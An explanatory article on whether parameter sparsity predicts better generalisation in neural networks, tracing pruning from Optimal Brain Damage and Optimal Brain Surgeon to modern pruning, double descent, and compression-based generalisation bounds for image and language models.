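# Does parameter sparsity predict better generalisation in trained neural networks?

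## What is being claimed when sparsity is linked to generalisation?

Parameter sparsity is the fraction of a neural network's weights that are zero, or that count as zero under a stated rule. A network with nine out of ten weights at zero has a sparsity of 90% and a density (the fraction that remains) of 10%. Generalisation is how well a trained network performs on data not used in its training. Many researchers have expected sparser networks to generalise better, because a network with fewer non-zero weights has less room to fit chance patterns in its training data. In *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, a survey of more than 300 papers, Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021) link sparsity to Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest account that fits the facts, and state that sparse networks generalise as well as the dense networks they came from, if not better.

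People mean at least three different things when they link sparsity to generalisation. Telling them apart takes some background on how networks learn and how researchers evaluate them.

### Training error, test error and the gap between them

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of numbers, called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Training sets the weights. The network processes an example, a loss function scores how far the output is from the correct answer, and an algorithm called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the score. The training loss is the average score over the training examples. For networks that sort images into classes, researchers also measure the training error, which is the share of training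 examples the network gets wrong, and the test error, which is the share it gets wrong in a separate set held back from training.

A network underfits when it does badly even on its training data. It overfits when it matches chance patterns in that data, such as a few mislabelled pictures, and does worse on new data as a result. The generalisation gap is the usual measure of overfitting. *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues, 2021) defines it as L − L̂, where L is the expected error on new examples from the same source as the training data and L̂ is the error on the training examples. Nobody can compute L exactly, so researchers estimate it with the error on a test set.

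A small gap is not the same as a low test error, and the two can move in opposite directions. Take a network before and after pruning, with invented figures:

| | Training error | Test error | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before pruning | 1% | 8% | 7 points |
| After pruning | 6% | 10% | 4 points |

Pruning can narrow the gap between training and test error while making the network less accurate on test data. In the extreme case, a network that guesses at random among ten equally common classes gets 90% wrong on both the training and test sets, so its gap is zero.

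The generalisation gap and test error can also rank real networks differently. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ruijs, Kosiakova and Javed (2026) trained two image classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing. A variant of the VGG16 architecture came close to 100% accuracy on its training data and reached 92.99% on held-out pictures. GoogLeNet, a much smaller design, reached 89.72%, but its training and validation accuracy stayed close together. Ruijs and colleagues credit GoogLeNet with the stronger generalisation. It does have the smaller gap, but the VGG16 variant's test error is about three percentage points lower.

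### Pruning, penalties and noise

Pruning means setting chosen weights to zero and keeping them there. Magnitude pruning picks the weights with the smallest absolute values. Some researchers prune once without retraining, while others alternate pruning with more training. Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, study an alternating method. They train the network to completion, remove a fixed share of the smallest remaining weights, reset the learning rate (the size of each training step) to an earlier value, retrain, and repeat until the network reaches the target sparsity. They note that practitioners can often remove 80–90% of the weights without raising test error.

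A penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows with the size of the weights, so training trades some fit for smaller weights. An L2 penalty, commonly known as weight decay, is the sum of the squared weights, and an L1 penalty is the sum of their absolute values. With strength λ, the L2 penalty pulls a weight w towards zero with a force of 2λw, which fades as the weight shrinks. The L1 pull is λ whatever the weight's size. For λ = 0.001 and w = 0.01, the L2 pull is 0.00002 and the L1 pull is 0.001, fifty times as strong. L2 therefore tends to leave many small weights and few exact zeros, while L1 can drive weights to exactly zero.

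Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons for each batch of training examples and then restores them, so it leaves no weight permanently at zero. According to *Regularisation in neural networks* (Opperman, Bosman and Malan, 2026), switching neurons off at random keeps each one from relying on particular others.

Computing the exact gradient takes a pass over the whole training set, so training usually estimates it from a small random batch. This adds some random error to every step, called mini-batch noise. The "stochastic" in stochastic gradient descent (SGD) refers to this randomness.

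Penalties and dropout are forms of regularisation, which covers anything in training that discourages fitting the training data too closely. It is less clear whether mini-batch noise has the same effect. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) cites experiments in which gradient descent on the full training set, which lacks this noise, did nearly as well as SGD for large networks.

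### Bias, variance and double descent

The classical case for smaller networks rests on the bias-variance decomposition. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of data. Bias is the error of the average prediction. Variance is the scatter of the individual predictions around that average. For squared error,

expected test error = bias² + variance + noise in the labels.

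A model with too few parameters has high bias because it cannot fit the real pattern, while one with too many has high variance because it also fits the quirks of its training sample. Test error plotted against model size should therefore form a U, and removing weights from a network that is larger than the optimum should lower its test error.

Test error in large networks does not follow the U-shaped curve. These networks are typically over-parameterised, meaning that they have more weights than they need to fit every training example. The interpolation threshold is the size at which training error first reaches about zero. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) trained networks with a single hidden layer on 4,000 handwritten digits. Each digit had ten outputs, so the networks had 40,000 numbers to fit, and the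 threshold appeared at about 40,000 weights, or some 50 hidden neurons. As the researchers added neurons, test error fell, rose to a peak near the threshold, and then fell again, a pattern they named double descent.

*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) reports double descent in several modern architectures, including the Transformers used for language. The peak in test error was strongest when some of the training labels were deliberately corrupted. With clean labels, it flattened to a plateau on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, but a peak remained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

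Error falls a second time because larger models can fit the data with a smoother function. At the threshold, roughly one setting of the weights fits the data, and its output has to bend sharply to do so. Far beyond the threshold, many settings fit, and training tends to find one with small weights and a smooth output. Belkin and colleagues show this by fitting a curve through ten data points. With 40 random components, the curve had a coefficient norm (a measure of the overall size of its weights) of about 695. With 4,000 components, the norm was about 159 and the curve was visibly smoother.

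The explanation for deep networks is still incomplete. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained image networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels randomised. Networks trained with ordinary SGD showed the peak in test loss, but no pronounced peak appeared when they averaged the predictions of eight training runs with added noise. This suggests that much of the peak comes from variance, the erratic behaviour of any single fit. However, the noisy runs also included a term that acts much like weight decay, which may explain part of the difference.

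*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that double descent does not contradict the bias-variance decomposition, because the variance term can rise sharply near the threshold and then fall. It also notes that double descent does not mean larger models always generalise better. OpenAI's *deep double descent*, a plain summary of the work by Nakkiran and colleagues, describes the pattern in networks trained without regularisation or early stopping (halting before the fit is complete). *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that the pattern should not be expected with early stopping. Wilson remarks that many language models are not over-parameterised, despite their size.

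*Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) reports that the double-descent curve returns to a U shape when test error is plotted against the number of parameters a model effectively uses at test time, instead of the raw count. Wilson likewise calls parameter counting "a poor proxy for model complexity". Measuring sparsity also involves counting parameters, but only the non-zero ones, so separate evidence is needed that this count tracks complexity any better than the raw count.

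The two pictures imply opposite effects of pruning. Removing weights from an overfitted network should improve generalisation on the classical U, but worsen it past the interpolation threshold. Jin and colleagues call the classical view the size-reduction hypothesis and observe that practitioners routinely prune over-parameterised networks and often see test error improve anyway. Opperman and colleagues list the same conflict among the field's unresolved contradictions. It may be less of a contradiction than it looks, because a pruned network's weights come from training a large network, and often from extra training afterwards, so it differs from a network that was small from the start.

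### Imposed, encouraged and observed sparsity

Two networks can both be 90% sparse for quite different reasons.

Pruning sets weights to exactly zero, and the experimenter chooses how many. This makes possible, at least in principle, a controlled comparison of the same network with and without those weights.

With an L1 penalty, the experimenter chooses the penalty's strength, and the resulting sparsity depends on that strength and the data. The penalty also shrinks the weights that remain nonzero, so any improvement in test error may be due to this shrinkage rather than to the zeros.

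Researchers can also measure sparsity in a network trained as dense, without removing any weights. Ruijs and colleagues did this with their two classifiers, using the rule from magnitude pruning to count the weights below various cut-offs. They found that 17.83% of the weights in the VGG16 variant and 10.04% in GoogLeNet were below 0.005 in absolute value. With a cut-off of 0.001, the figures drop to 3.59% and 2.01%, so how sparse such a network appears depends largely on the threshold. These weights need not be exactly zero, and the count alone does not show what would happen if they were deleted.

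Kuhn and colleagues propose a measure called prunability. They prune a trained network once, without retraining, and record the smallest fraction of weights they can keep without the training loss rising by more than a set tolerance (10% in their experiments). They delete weights only to take this measurement. A smaller fraction means a more prunable network.

### Three claims

With these distinctions in place, the link between sparsity and generalisation comes apart into three claims:

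1. Pruning a given network improves it.
2. Among trained networks, the sparser ones generalise better.
3. Sparsity shows that redundant features have gone from the network.

The claim that pruning improves a network is a comparison of the same network before and after pruning. It goes back at least to Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1989, and it is what Hoefler and colleagues mean when they compare sparse networks with the dense originals. Opperman and colleagues tested pruning on ten datasets, training each network 15 times, and found a significant improvement on only one dataset.

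The claim that sparser networks generalise better is a comparison between different networks. Kuhn and colleagues put it most directly, saying that a model generalises better when it "uses" a smaller fraction of its weights. *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (Nong and Ledent, 2026) treats it as an established finding about networks that depend on a small subset of active weights. Part of the support it cites is the pruning literature, though much of that work tests whether pruning improves a given network. The claim must also specify how generalisation is measured. Of the two classifiers that Ruijs and colleagues trained, the one with more near-zero weights had the larger generalisation gap but the lower test error. The gap counts against the claim and the test error supports it, though two networks of different design could not settle the matter in any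 case.

The claim about redundancy concerns what a network computes. A feature is a pattern in the input that some part of the network responds to. It is redundant if the network also carries the same information elsewhere, though it may still be important. *Adaptive Structured Pruning of Convolutional Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2026) compares a network trained with a sparsity constraint to an ordinary one, finds only a few channels strongly active, and concludes that the constraint eliminated redundant features. That finding is about activations, the values flowing through the network, rather than weights. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Most of its networks for telling 0 from 1 lost no discernible accuracy when 99% of their weights were removed, and it takes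 this as strong evidence of a highly redundant representation. Each interpretation of sparsity may be right for the networks studied, but neither can serve as a general rule.

None of the three claims establishes another. Suppose network A misclassifies 10% of test images and can keep its training loss with a tenth of its weights, while network B misclassifies 6% and needs half of its weights. If pruning lowers each test error by one percentage point, it improves both networks, but A, the sparser one, still has the higher error. Conversely, sparser networks can generalise better even if pruning doesn't help. If five networks are trained with increasing weight decay, the stronger penalties may both push more weights towards zero and lower the test error. Deleting the small weights might still not improve generalisation, because weight decay produced both effects.

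Redundancy is also distinct from both sparsity and generalisation. In a layer that reads images of 28 × 28 pixels, each neuron has 784 incoming weights. If two neurons have the same bias and the same nine non-zero weights on the same nine pixels, both are almost 99% sparse, but one duplicates the other. Deleting the duplicate and adding its outgoing weights to those of the remaining neuron gives a network with fewer weights and less redundancy. Its outputs don't change, so its test error doesn't either.

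## Why did early researchers expect smaller networks to generalise better?

In the late 1980s, theorists described learning as a search through all the functions that a network can represent. Each training example rules out the functions that get it wrong, so a network that can represent more functions needs more examples. Curve fitting also suggested that smaller networks would generalise better, since low-order polynomials usually interpolate between data points better than high-order ones. Researchers had no easy way to count the functions a network could represent, so they counted its weights instead. Martin and Pittman (1989), in *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits*, describe this reasoning in order to question it. They cite an estimate by Baum and Haussler which implies that a network needs about ten training examples per weight to reduce its error on new data to 10%. For Martin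 and Pittman's largest networks, that came to roughly a million examples.

Removing weights looked easier than collecting so much data. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989) followed the basic design principle of minimising the number of free parameters (numbers that training sets) without weakening the network too much. Their network for reading US postal codes had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 free parameters, because many connections shared a weight. Pruning applied the same principle to trained networks.

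### Optimal Brain Damage

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, start from the classical view that, for a fixed amount of data, the best network balances training error against complexity. They measure complexity by the number of non-zero free parameters, a measure they call "time-honored (albeit inexact)". Their method, also named Optimal Brain Damage (OBD), reduces that number while increasing training error as little as possible.

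Deleting each weight in turn and measuring the error again would take far too long. Le Cun and colleagues instead predict the cost from the shape of the error surface around the trained network. If each weight wᵢ changes by a small amount δwᵢ, a Taylor expansion gives the change in the training error E:

δE = Σ gᵢδwᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢδwᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼδwᵢδwⱼ (for i ≠ j) + higher-order terms.

Here gᵢ is the slope of the error with respect to weight i, hᵢᵢ is the curvature of the error with respect to the same weight, and hᵢⱼ describes how changes to weights i and j interact. The h terms form the Hessian matrix, which has about 6.5 million entries for a network of 2,600 parameters.

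Three approximations make the sum manageable. Le Cun and colleagues prune only after training has converged, when every slope is zero, so the first sum disappears (the "extremal" approximation). They ignore interactions between weights, which removes the hᵢⱼ terms (the "diagonal" approximation). They also treat the error surface as a simple bowl, so that the higher-order terms are negligible (the "quadratic" approximation). Deleting weight k means changing it by −wₖ, so the predicted rise in training error is

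sₖ = hₖₖwₖ² / 2.

"Optimal Brain Damage" (OBD) defines a weight's saliency as half the curvature of the training error with respect to that weight, multiplied by the weight squared. Ranking weights by saliency can give a quite different order from ranking them by size. Suppose one weight is 0.1 with a curvature of 50, and another is 0.5 with a curvature of 1. Their saliencies are 0.25 and 0.125, so OBD would delete the larger weight first, while magnitude pruning would delete the smaller.

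In the full procedure, the user trains the network, computes the saliencies, fixes some of the least salient weights at zero, and then repeats these steps.

The saliency formula estimates only how deleting a weight affects the training error. Under the three approximations, deleting a weight at a minimum of the training error can only raise that error or leave it unchanged. Any improvement on test data must therefore come from the drop in complexity, and the method was based on the premise that lower complexity improves test performance. In the textbook *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) point out that if pruning removes only elements that barely affect the output, the network still computes much the same function, and there is no reason for it to generalise any better.

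### The digit experiment

Le Cun and colleagues tested OBD on the postal-code network with 2,578 free parameters, using about 9,300 training examples and 3,350 test examples. (These figures match the numbers of handwritten and printed digits that Le Cun, Boser and colleagues give for the whole collection, which they split differently, so the description of the two sets may be slightly off.)

Deleting parameters by saliency raised the training error much less than deleting them by magnitude, and random deletion raised it far more than either. The predicted rise in error matched the actual rise for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. After that the two diverged, partly because the prediction ignored interactions between weights, which began to matter. With retraining, performance on both the training and test sets stayed almost the same until about 1,500 parameters, or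 some 60%, had been deleted.

This is good evidence that the network could work with far fewer parameters, but not that removing them improves generalisation, because the test error did not noticeably fall. One possible reason is that Le Cun, Boser and colleagues had already used OBD to derive this smaller network from an earlier design with four times as many free parameters.

That earlier redesign gave a more encouraging result. Le Cun and colleagues charted the saliencies of the older network's 10,000 parameters and found that they could halve the number of parameters by removing the second-to-last layer. The mean squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by 50% on the test set, yet the network misclassified fewer test digits. Whether the cut improved generalisation therefore depends on which test measure is used. They report a slight increase in recognition accuracy over the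 whole project, including the changes they made by hand. Because they also altered the architecture, the increase cannot be attributed to the smaller number of parameters alone.

### What the redundancy argument originally meant

Le Cun and colleagues expect simple networks, meaning those that need only a few bits to describe, to do better on new data, because such a network has "presumably" captured what matters in the training data and "removed the redundancy from it". This is an early source for the claim that sparsity shows redundant features have gone, but the original sentence is about redundancy in the training data, not in the network's features.

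Le Cun, Boser and colleagues attribute their network's fast learning to the redundancy of real data, meaning repetition in the data rather than in the network. In handwritten digits, neighbouring pixels tend to match, and one person's 7 looks much like another's. A network could capture these regularities very compactly and still contain two neurons that do the same job.

Le Cun and colleagues offer description length as a better measure of simplicity than the number of free parameters, so "simple" here does not mean the same as sparse. Sparsity can shorten the description, since a zero takes little space to record, but a network with a few very precise weights could need more bits than one with many coarse weights. Theorists later used description length to derive formal bounds on test error. In 1989 the link between description length and generalisation was still a conjecture, hence the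 word "presumably", and the digit experiment did not measure redundancy in either the data or the network.

### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, objected to the diagonal approximation. In every problem they examined, the interactions between weights were large, so OBD often deleted the wrong ones. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon (OBS), keeps the whole Hessian matrix H and adjusts all the other weights when it deletes one. Among all the changes that bring weight k to zero, they look for the one that raises the training error least. The solution is

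δw = −(wₖ / [H⁻¹]ₖₖ) H⁻¹eₖ, at a cost of Lₖ = wₖ² / (2[H⁻¹]ₖₖ),

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, [H⁻¹]ₖₖ is its kth diagonal entry, and eₖ is a vector with a one in position k and zeros elsewhere. If the weights do not interact, Lₖ reduces to the OBD saliency.

Suppose two weights both equal 1, with a curvature of 2 each and an interaction term of 1.8, so that they have nearly the same effect. OBD holds the other weight fixed and estimates that deleting either one raises the error by 2 × 1² / 2 = 1. OBS adjusts the remaining weight from 1 to 1.9 and estimates an increase of only 0.19. OBS can therefore find a kind of redundancy that OBD misses. Reed and Marks give an extreme case of the same problem, in which two neurons cancel each other out, so the pair contributes nothing. Removing either neuron alone has a strong effect, so a method that tests them one at a time keeps both.

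Hassibi and Stork demonstrated the point on XOR, the task of answering "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. They trained a nine-weight network to zero error, then used magnitude pruning, OBD and OBS to delete one weight each from separate copies. Each method removed a different weight. Only the network pruned by OBS could still solve the task, and retraining did not fix the other two. When they trained the network again from other starting points, OBS deleted the right weight every time, while magnitude pruning and OBD sometimes did.

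The example shows that the smallest weight in a network can be essential, so a small weight is not necessarily unused. It provides no evidence about generalisation, because XOR has only four possible inputs and the network trained on all of them.

### Did test error fall?

Hassibi and Stork next tested OBS on the MONK's problems, three artificial benchmarks for learning rules from examples. They compared it with networks that another team had trained using weight decay.

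| Problem | Weights before | Weights after OBS | Test accuracy before | Test accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MONK 1 | 58 | 14 | 100% | 100% |
| MONK 2 | 39 | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| MONK 3 | 39 | 4 | 97.2% | 97.2% |

OBS removed between 62% and 90% of the weights without retraining, and test accuracy did not change on any of the three MONK problems. Accuracy was already 100% on the first two. On MONK 3, weight decay had raised it from 93.1% to 97.2% before any pruning, and pruning did not raise it further. Hassibi and Stork also note that the pruned networks were simple enough for a person to recover the logical rules behind the data.

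Hassibi and Stork pruned NETtalk, a network that learns to pronounce English text. It started with 5,546 weights and a test error of 5,259. They pruned it to 2,438 weights, retrained it, and pruned it again to 1,560. The final network had 72% fewer weights than the original, and its test error was 4,701, about 11% lower.

This is the only improvement in test performance among their results. The pruned network had an extra round of training that the original did not, so the gain could have come from retraining, from removing weights, or from both. Separating these effects would require knowing how the full network performed after the same extra training.

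A follow-up came closer to separating the two. In *Optimal Brain Surgeon* (OBS), Hassibi, Stork and colleagues (1993) built a classification task with overlapping categories, so that no network could get every case right. They trained a 64-weight network on 1,000 examples and tested it on another 1,000. Test error fell steadily as OBS removed the first 22 weights without retraining, but tended to rise with OBD, which retrained the network after every deletion.

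OBS involved no extra training here, so extra training cannot explain its gain. The researchers suggest that retraining lets the network fit the noise in the training data again. OBS avoids this because its formula leaves out the part of the Hessian that depends on the network's remaining errors, so its adjustments keep the outputs close to their previous values rather than reducing those errors. If the researchers are right, retraining can hide a benefit of pruning as well as create the appearance of one. But OBS also changes every remaining weight at each step, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of setting weights to zero.

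Hassibi and colleagues also tested whether pruning adds anything to early stopping, by halting training at the lowest test error and then pruning. OBS lowered the test error further, reaching a minimum after 17 deletions, while OBD gave no consistent improvement. The gain was small, at most about 5% judging by the range of their graph. They used the test set to choose when to stop both training and pruning, so the minimum probably overstates the benefit of OBS, though the steady decline before it is less likely to be due to chance.

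Their last experiment pruned a 65-weight network for controlling a photocopier. The network's test error was 0.0124 before pruning. With 34 weights left, the error was almost unchanged at 0.012 using OBS, but nearly twice as high, at 0.023, using OBD. Both pruned networks came from the same original and had the same number of weights, so that number was evidently a poor guide to how well either would generalise.

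### Early evidence that size did little harm

Some researchers doubted the premise from the start. At the same 1989 conference where Le Cun and colleagues presented OBD, Martin and Pittman reported that the number of weights had a negligible effect on generalisation. They trained networks with 18,560 to 142,103 parameters to read digits from bank cheques, using up to 35,200 training examples. The smaller networks did no better on new digits. Sharing weights cut one design from about 62,000 parameters to fewer than 5,000 but helped only slightly, mostly when training data were scarce. About 5,000 examples were enough for good results, although the theory seemed to require about a million.

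Martin and Pittman suggest that gradient descent visits only a tiny share of the functions a network could represent, so the total number of functions matters little. They concede that they usually stopped training at an error of 2–3%, which may have prevented overfitting. They also concede that deleting unimportant weights, as in Optimal Brain Damage (OBD), might reduce capacity better than building a smaller network.

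Caruana, Lawrence and Giles (2000), in *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, tested whether smaller networks generalise better, using only 100 to 1,000 training examples, where their advantage should have been greatest. They trained networks of about 500 to 100,000 parameters on seven tasks and used early stopping. Oversized networks did worse on only three tasks, and not by much. Choosing a network slightly too small usually harmed generalisation more than choosing one far too large.

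They found a likely reason why excess size did no harm by tracking a network with 800 hidden neurons as it trained. Its predictions first resembled those of the best network with 10 hidden neurons, then the best with 25, then the best with 50. Training starts from small weights and takes many steps to build up large ones, so a big network learns simple functions before complicated ones, and early stopping can end training at a suitable point. NETtalk was among the four tasks on which excess size did no harm, which makes it harder to attribute Hassibi and Stork's 11% improvement to having fewer weights, although the training methods differed.

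These experiments undermine the reason for expecting pruning to improve generalisation, but they do not rule out a benefit because they compared networks of different sizes. The older intuition has held up better for inputs than for weights. *When less is more* (Christakis and Drikakis, 2026) shows that discarding input variables unrelated to the quantity a network predicts typically improves its predictions when data are scarce.

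### The explanation reaches deep learning

Han and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, applied pruning to much larger networks, mainly to save memory and computation. They pruned weights by magnitude, retrained the network, and repeated the cycle where useful. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they cut the image classifier AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, and the larger VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million, without losing accuracy.

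Accuracy rose slightly in some cases, and Han and colleagues explained this as researchers had in 1989, by saying that pruning had found the right capacity for the network and so reduced overfitting. They also described the deleted weights as redundant connections, whereas Le Cun and colleagues had located the redundancy in the data.

The improvements after pruning are too small to support much of an explanation. AlexNet's error in naming the main object in a picture fell from 42.78% to 42.77%. A small digit-reading network's error fell from 1.64% to 1.59%, a difference of five images in a test set of 10,000. AlexNet took 75 hours to train and another 173 hours to retrain after pruning, so the pruned network was trained for more than three times as long as the unpruned one. Researchers later tried to control for this difference in their experiments.

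## Does theory guarantee that a sparse network generalises?

In 1989, researchers had only conjectured that a network with a short description should do well on new data. Theorists have since proved a version of this. If the description of a trained network takes few bits compared with the number of training examples, its generalisation gap is very probably small. Sparsity can help a network meet this condition because zeros take few bits to describe, but many sparse networks don't meet it and some dense ones do.

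### The counting bound

If someone fixes all the weights of a network before collecting any data, the training error is an unbiased estimate of the error on new data. Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with n independent examples, the probability that the error on new data exceeds the training error by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²).

This argument fails for a trained network because training picks the network using the same examples that are used to measure its error. Given enough candidates, some will fit the sample by luck. We can fix this by making the guarantee hold for every candidate at once. If each of M candidates has a probability of at most δ/M of breaking the limit, the probability that any of them breaks it is at most δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δ/M gives t = √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

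The candidates need not have equal shares of δ. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, prove a version in which network h receives the share P(h)δ. The numbers P(h) must not depend on the training data and must add up to at most one. A natural choice is P(h) = 2^(−B), where B is the length in bits of h's description under a code agreed in advance. These shares add up to at most one as long as no complete description is the beginning of another. Since ln(1/P(h)) = B ln 2, with probability at least 1 − δ every network satisfies

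generalisation gap ≤ √((B ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

The proof makes no assumption about the architecture or training method, but the bound covers only the exact network that the description reproduces. If a researcher prunes or rounds a network to shorten its description, the bound applies to the altered network, not the original.

### A network with a million weights

To describe a sparse network, first state which k of its d weights are non-zero, then give their values. There are C(d,k) ways to choose k weights out of d, so the positions take about log₂ C(d,k) bits. At b bits per value, the total is

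B ≈ log₂ C(d,k) + kb.

The table applies this to a network with d = 1,000,000, b = 8 and δ = 0.05. The two training-set sizes are roughly those of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

| Non-zero weights | Bits for positions | Bits for values | Bound, n = 50,000 | Bound, n = 1.2 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 8,000,000 | 7.45 | 1.52 |
| 10,000 | 81,000 | 80,000 | 1.06 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 11,400 | 8,000 | 0.37 | 0.07 |

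An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 1.06 is vacuous, meaning that it guarantees nothing better than guessing. With 50,000 examples, even 99% sparsity is not enough for a guarantee. The labels of 50,000 pictures in ten classes take up to 166,000 bits to record. A 161,000-bit description of the network could hold nearly all of them, so its length does not rule out memorisation. With 1.2 million examples, the same network has a gap of at most 22 percentage points.

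Storing the positions of the surviving weights takes about as many bits as storing their values. If k of d weights survive, each position takes about log₂(d/k) + 1.44 bits, which is 8.1 bits when one weight in a hundred survives and 11.4 bits when one in a thousand does. A dense network with 20,000 weights would have about the same description length as a pruned network with 10,000 weights scattered among a million, so counting only non-zero weights understates a pruned network's complexity.

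The positions of the surviving weights take extra bits to describe because the data determined which weights survived. If someone had fixed the positions before seeing any data, the positions would be part of the agreed code and need no bits. The description would shrink to 80,000 bits, and the bound for 50,000 examples would fall from 1.06 to 0.74.

### Why a sparser network need not be the better one

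An upper bound gives only the largest value the gap can take. Of the two pruned networks in the table, the sparser one has a gap of at most 0.37 on 50,000 examples, but its actual gap might be 0.10 while the other network's is 0.02. A network can also have a small gap and a high test error. For example, a network with every weight at zero has a very short description and almost no gap, but it gives the same output for every input.

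A bound can rank two models in the wrong order, as Lotfi and colleagues found with GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights. They trained one copy in a restricted form with a short description and compared it with an ordinary copy. The loss is the average number of bits needed to encode each token (a word or part of a word), and guessing gives 15.62. For the restricted model, the bound guaranteed a loss of at most 12.12, and the measured loss on held-out text was 10.53. For the ordinary model, the bound was 70.76, which is vacuous because it is higher than the loss from guessing, but the measured loss was only 4.35. Lotfi and colleagues also report that the restricted model often produced ungrammatical text.

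A short description doesn't require zeros either. If a layer's million weights form a 1,000 × 1,000 table of rank 10, the table is the product of a 1,000 × 10 table and a 10 × 1,000 table, which together hold 20,000 numbers. At 8 bits each, these numbers take 160,000 bits, almost exactly as many as the 99% sparse network needs, even though all million weights may be non-zero.

Quantisation, which rounds weights to a few allowed values, also shortens the description. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) measures description length by quantising a model and compressing the result with an ordinary file compressor. Having many zeros makes the compressed file smaller, but any other value would have the same effect if it were equally common.

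### Compression bounds for real networks

*Bound to Disagree* (2026) sums up the principle behind a decade of work on compression: a model should generalise well if researchers can shorten its code without hurting its performance, whether by training fewer parameters or by quantising. The first generalisation bounds of this kind for realistic networks relied on pruning. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) pruned all but 1.5% of the 431,000 weights in LeNet-5, a digit-reading network, and stored the remaining weights at 4 bits each. The counting formula gives a size of about 9 kilobytes, two thirds of it for the weights' positions, and their actual code took 8.1 kilobytes.

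They cut this to an effective 6.2 kilobytes with a PAC-Bayes bound, a generalisation of the counting argument. The bound applies to a random network drawn from a distribution centred on the trained weights, rather than to a single fixed network. It replaces the description length with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far that distribution is from a prior, a distribution chosen before training. The bound on the gap grows roughly as √(KL/n). If a network works equally well when noise shifts its weights slightly, the weights do not need precise values, so they add fewer bits to the bound.

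The resulting bound guarantees that LeNet-5 misreads at most 46% of new digits. On ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues pruned 67% of a compact network's weights and proved an upper bound of 96.5% on its error rate. Guessing among ImageNet's thousand classes gives an error rate of 99.9%, and the pruned network's measured error was about 40%. This was the first non-vacuous guarantee at that scale, but both bounds are far too loose to show which of two good networks generalises better.

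Zhou and colleagues also proved a partial converse. A network that does better on its training examples than on new ones contains information about which examples it saw, so a training method that tends to overfit cannot, on average, produce networks with very short descriptions. They tested this by training a 56-layer network on 40,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with some or all of the labels randomised. Even when all the labels were random, so that nothing could generalise, they could prune half of the weights with essentially no loss of training accuracy. Beyond 50%, accuracy fell faster for the networks with more random labels. A moderately sparse network may therefore have only memorised its training data, and only heavier pruning distinguished the networks that had learned patterns that generalise.

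Later work got stronger guarantees by giving up on pruning. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, trained LeNet-5 in the form

θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where θ is the full list of weights, θ₀ is a random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix and w is a short list of trainable numbers. Anyone can regenerate θ₀ and P from a random seed, so only w needs describing. The compressed size fell from 6.23 to 0.38 kilobytes and the bound on digit errors from 46% to 11.6%. Almost every weight in θ₀ + Pw is non-zero. A dense LeNet-5 thus has a much better guarantee than one that is 98.5% sparse. In the same work, Lotfi and colleagues say that compressibility implies generalisation but make no claim that good generalisation implies compressibility. They also found that their bounds favoured smaller models, although larger ones tend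 to generalise better.

Sparsity has played almost no part in generalisation bounds for language models. The restricted GPT-2 had a short description because of low rank and a random subspace like the one above. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, then obtained non-vacuous bounds for LLaMA2-70B using quantisation alone. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes 140 billion bits, or about 0.12 bits for each of the 1.2 trillion tokens in their dataset. The bound depends on this ratio. Treating tokens rather than whole documents as data points made the ratio small enough, but it also narrowed the guarantee, which covers newly drawn next words in contexts from the data but not new contexts.

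Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) found in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* that larger models lose less when quantised. Their bounds therefore tighten as models grow, provided the training data grow in proportion.

The strongest recent bounds come from encoding how to train a model rather than compressing its weights. In *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), a student model generates candidate training samples, a teacher model trained on real data selects among them, and the student learns from the selection. The code records only the selections, because anyone with the same starting weights and random seed can use them to repeat the training and obtain the identical student. A selection takes few bits when the teacher and student already make similar predictions, so the length of the code depends on what the student learned rather than on how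 many weights it has.

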